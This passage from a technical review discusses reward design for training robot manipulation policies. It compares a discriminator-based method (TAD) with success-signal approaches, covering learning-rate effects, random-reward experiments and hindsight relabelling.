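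A related result holds even when the reward ranks everything correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training is slow if the outputs a language model is likely to produce get nearly equal rewards. Their lower bound on training time grows in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3),

so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the bound tenfold. A less accurate reward model can therefore train a policy faster if it separates those outputs more clearly.

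But the discriminator's high accuracy may not have caused TAD's first failure. When Zhu and Wang next weakened the discriminator until its accuracy was between 70% and 80%, success stayed at about 26%. Adding the true task reward raised success only to 26.6%, so the problem may have been in how the policy learned from rewards.

The policy's learning rate, which controls the size of each update, seems to have been at least part of the problem. With the same discriminator design, about 78% accurate, the student reached 26.2% at a low learning rate and 68.8% at a rate 25 times higher. Even a student that learned from the teacher's scores reached only 28.1% at the low rate. The runs differed in length, so they don't exactly isolate the learning rate's effect, but they show that a discriminator's accuracy is a poor predictor of whether the policy will learn. Zhu and Wang did not test the 99.8%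 discriminator at the higher rate.

A pretrained policy may also start with a poor reward because its discriminator is untrained. In *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) find that errors in the reward then become the main source of poor performance. They propose deriving an initial reward from the same behavioural cloning that trains the initial policy. TAD does not train its discriminator before fine-tuning, while SVM first trains its discriminator on the policy's first 20 attempts.

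### Improvement under random rewards

Zhu and Wang also replaced the discriminator's output with random noise. During training, the student's success rate still peaked at 42%.

The 42% peak comes from practice episodes, where the student samples its actions according to their probabilities, whereas in evaluations it always takes the most likely action. The researchers did not evaluate the random-reward student that way, so the 42% is not comparable with its starting success rate of 26.2%. Practice success also fluctuates widely, ranging from 41.8% to 77.0% between rounds 150 and 300 for the student with the real discriminator.

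Language models provide better evidence that random rewards can bring out abilities from pretraining. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, took two versions of the same model, one saved shortly after the other during training. They trained both on identical answers to arithmetic problems, with identical random rewards, and repeated this 16 times. When the answers came from the earlier version, that version improved by an average of 0.6 percentage points and the later one by 4.5. The later version's best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%.

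The rewards contained no information about which answers were correct, so Mao and colleagues attribute the difference to abilities that the later version already had but rarely used. Other researchers attribute such gains to the way the training algorithm limits its updates. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), random rewards did not consistently improve performance in some experiments, and sometimes harmed it.

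A single training run can be misleading, as the average gain was 4.5 points but the best run reached 80%. TAD scored high in several evaluations, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but these evaluations all come from one run and its continuations. A convincing test would train several students on random rewards at the higher learning rate and evaluate them the same way as the others.

### The task reward behind the teacher

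TAD's student trained without a task reward, but its teacher was trained with one. The teacher is a published model from RLinf, a software project for training robot policies. In *RLinf-VLA*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) report that GRPO with a reward for task success raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on these plate tasks from 28.13% to 94.14%. Someone had to write the success check in the simulator, and the teacher's recordings passed on to the student what the teacher had learned from that check.

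The student's starting point may also have depended on hand-written code. RLinf's *RL with ManiSkill Benchmark* says the project prepared its basic OpenVLA-OFT model with recordings from a motion planner, a program that computes the arm's path to a target. TAD's student had a similar initial success rate, but Zhu and Wang do not say that it was the same model.

Zang and colleagues trained the teacher with a reward for succeeding at least once during an episode, so the reward did not depend on whether the object stayed on the plate. The teacher succeeded at some point in 93.8% of episodes, but the task was complete at the end of only 77.3%. In one episode, TAD's student put the object on the plate, then picked it up again and took it away.

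A student that imitates such a teacher could learn this habit, but the figures don't show that it did. Before TAD, the student lost 23% of its successes by the end of the episode. The best TAD student lost the same share, and the teacher lost 18%.

Success labels also influenced TAD's design. Zhu and Wang tried nine configurations, one of which crashed before evaluation, and measured task success to see what worked. A team with only the teacher's recordings would have had to choose a learning rate without those measurements.

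### What resemblance leaves out

The eight joint positions TAD uses don't show where the object or the plate is. If the object slips from the arm's grip and the arm still makes the teacher's movements, the discriminator may reward it nearly as much as a successful attempt. A success signal distinguishes the two attempts even if the arm moved identically in both. A discriminator with video could also use the object's position, but it would still reward resemblance to the teacher and might miss a small difference that determines whether the task is done.

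A success signal also lets the robot learn from behaviour its teacher never showed. If an SVM robot finds a shorter route to the plate, the successful episode becomes a positive example. TAD's discriminator would score the same route low, just as D_goal would penalize a tower better than any the operators built.

Zang and colleagues used a success signal to train a policy in simulation to close a drawer, then ran it on a physical arm. It succeeded in 8 of 10 trials, as did a policy that had only copied demonstrations. But the copying policy often rotated the gripper before pushing, a habit of the human operators, while the policy trained with the success signal pushed the drawer directly.

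Adding a success signal does not always help, however. When Zhu and Wang mixed a small task reward into TAD after round 150, success at any point rose only from 68.8% to 69.5%, and success at the end did not change. They gave the task reward a weight of 0.05 and the log-odds a weight of 1. Most of SVM's simulated experiments reversed these weights, so the success signal counted 400 times as much relative to the log-odds as it did in TAD. TAD's result is therefore weak evidence of what a stronger success signal would have done.

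A success signal alone also does not solve the exploration problem, because a GRPO group provides nothing to learn from if every attempt in it fails. SVM has the same problem until it gets its first positive example, from either a successful attempt or a demonstration.

*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relabels these failures, using a vision-language model to identify what the robot did accomplish. A robot told to put a green container in a bowl might put a roll of tape there instead. The attempt fails the original instruction but is a useful example for "put the tape in the bowl". On a physical Franka arm, 160 practice attempts with this relabelling raised success from 0% to 56%, while ordinary GRPO reached 22%.
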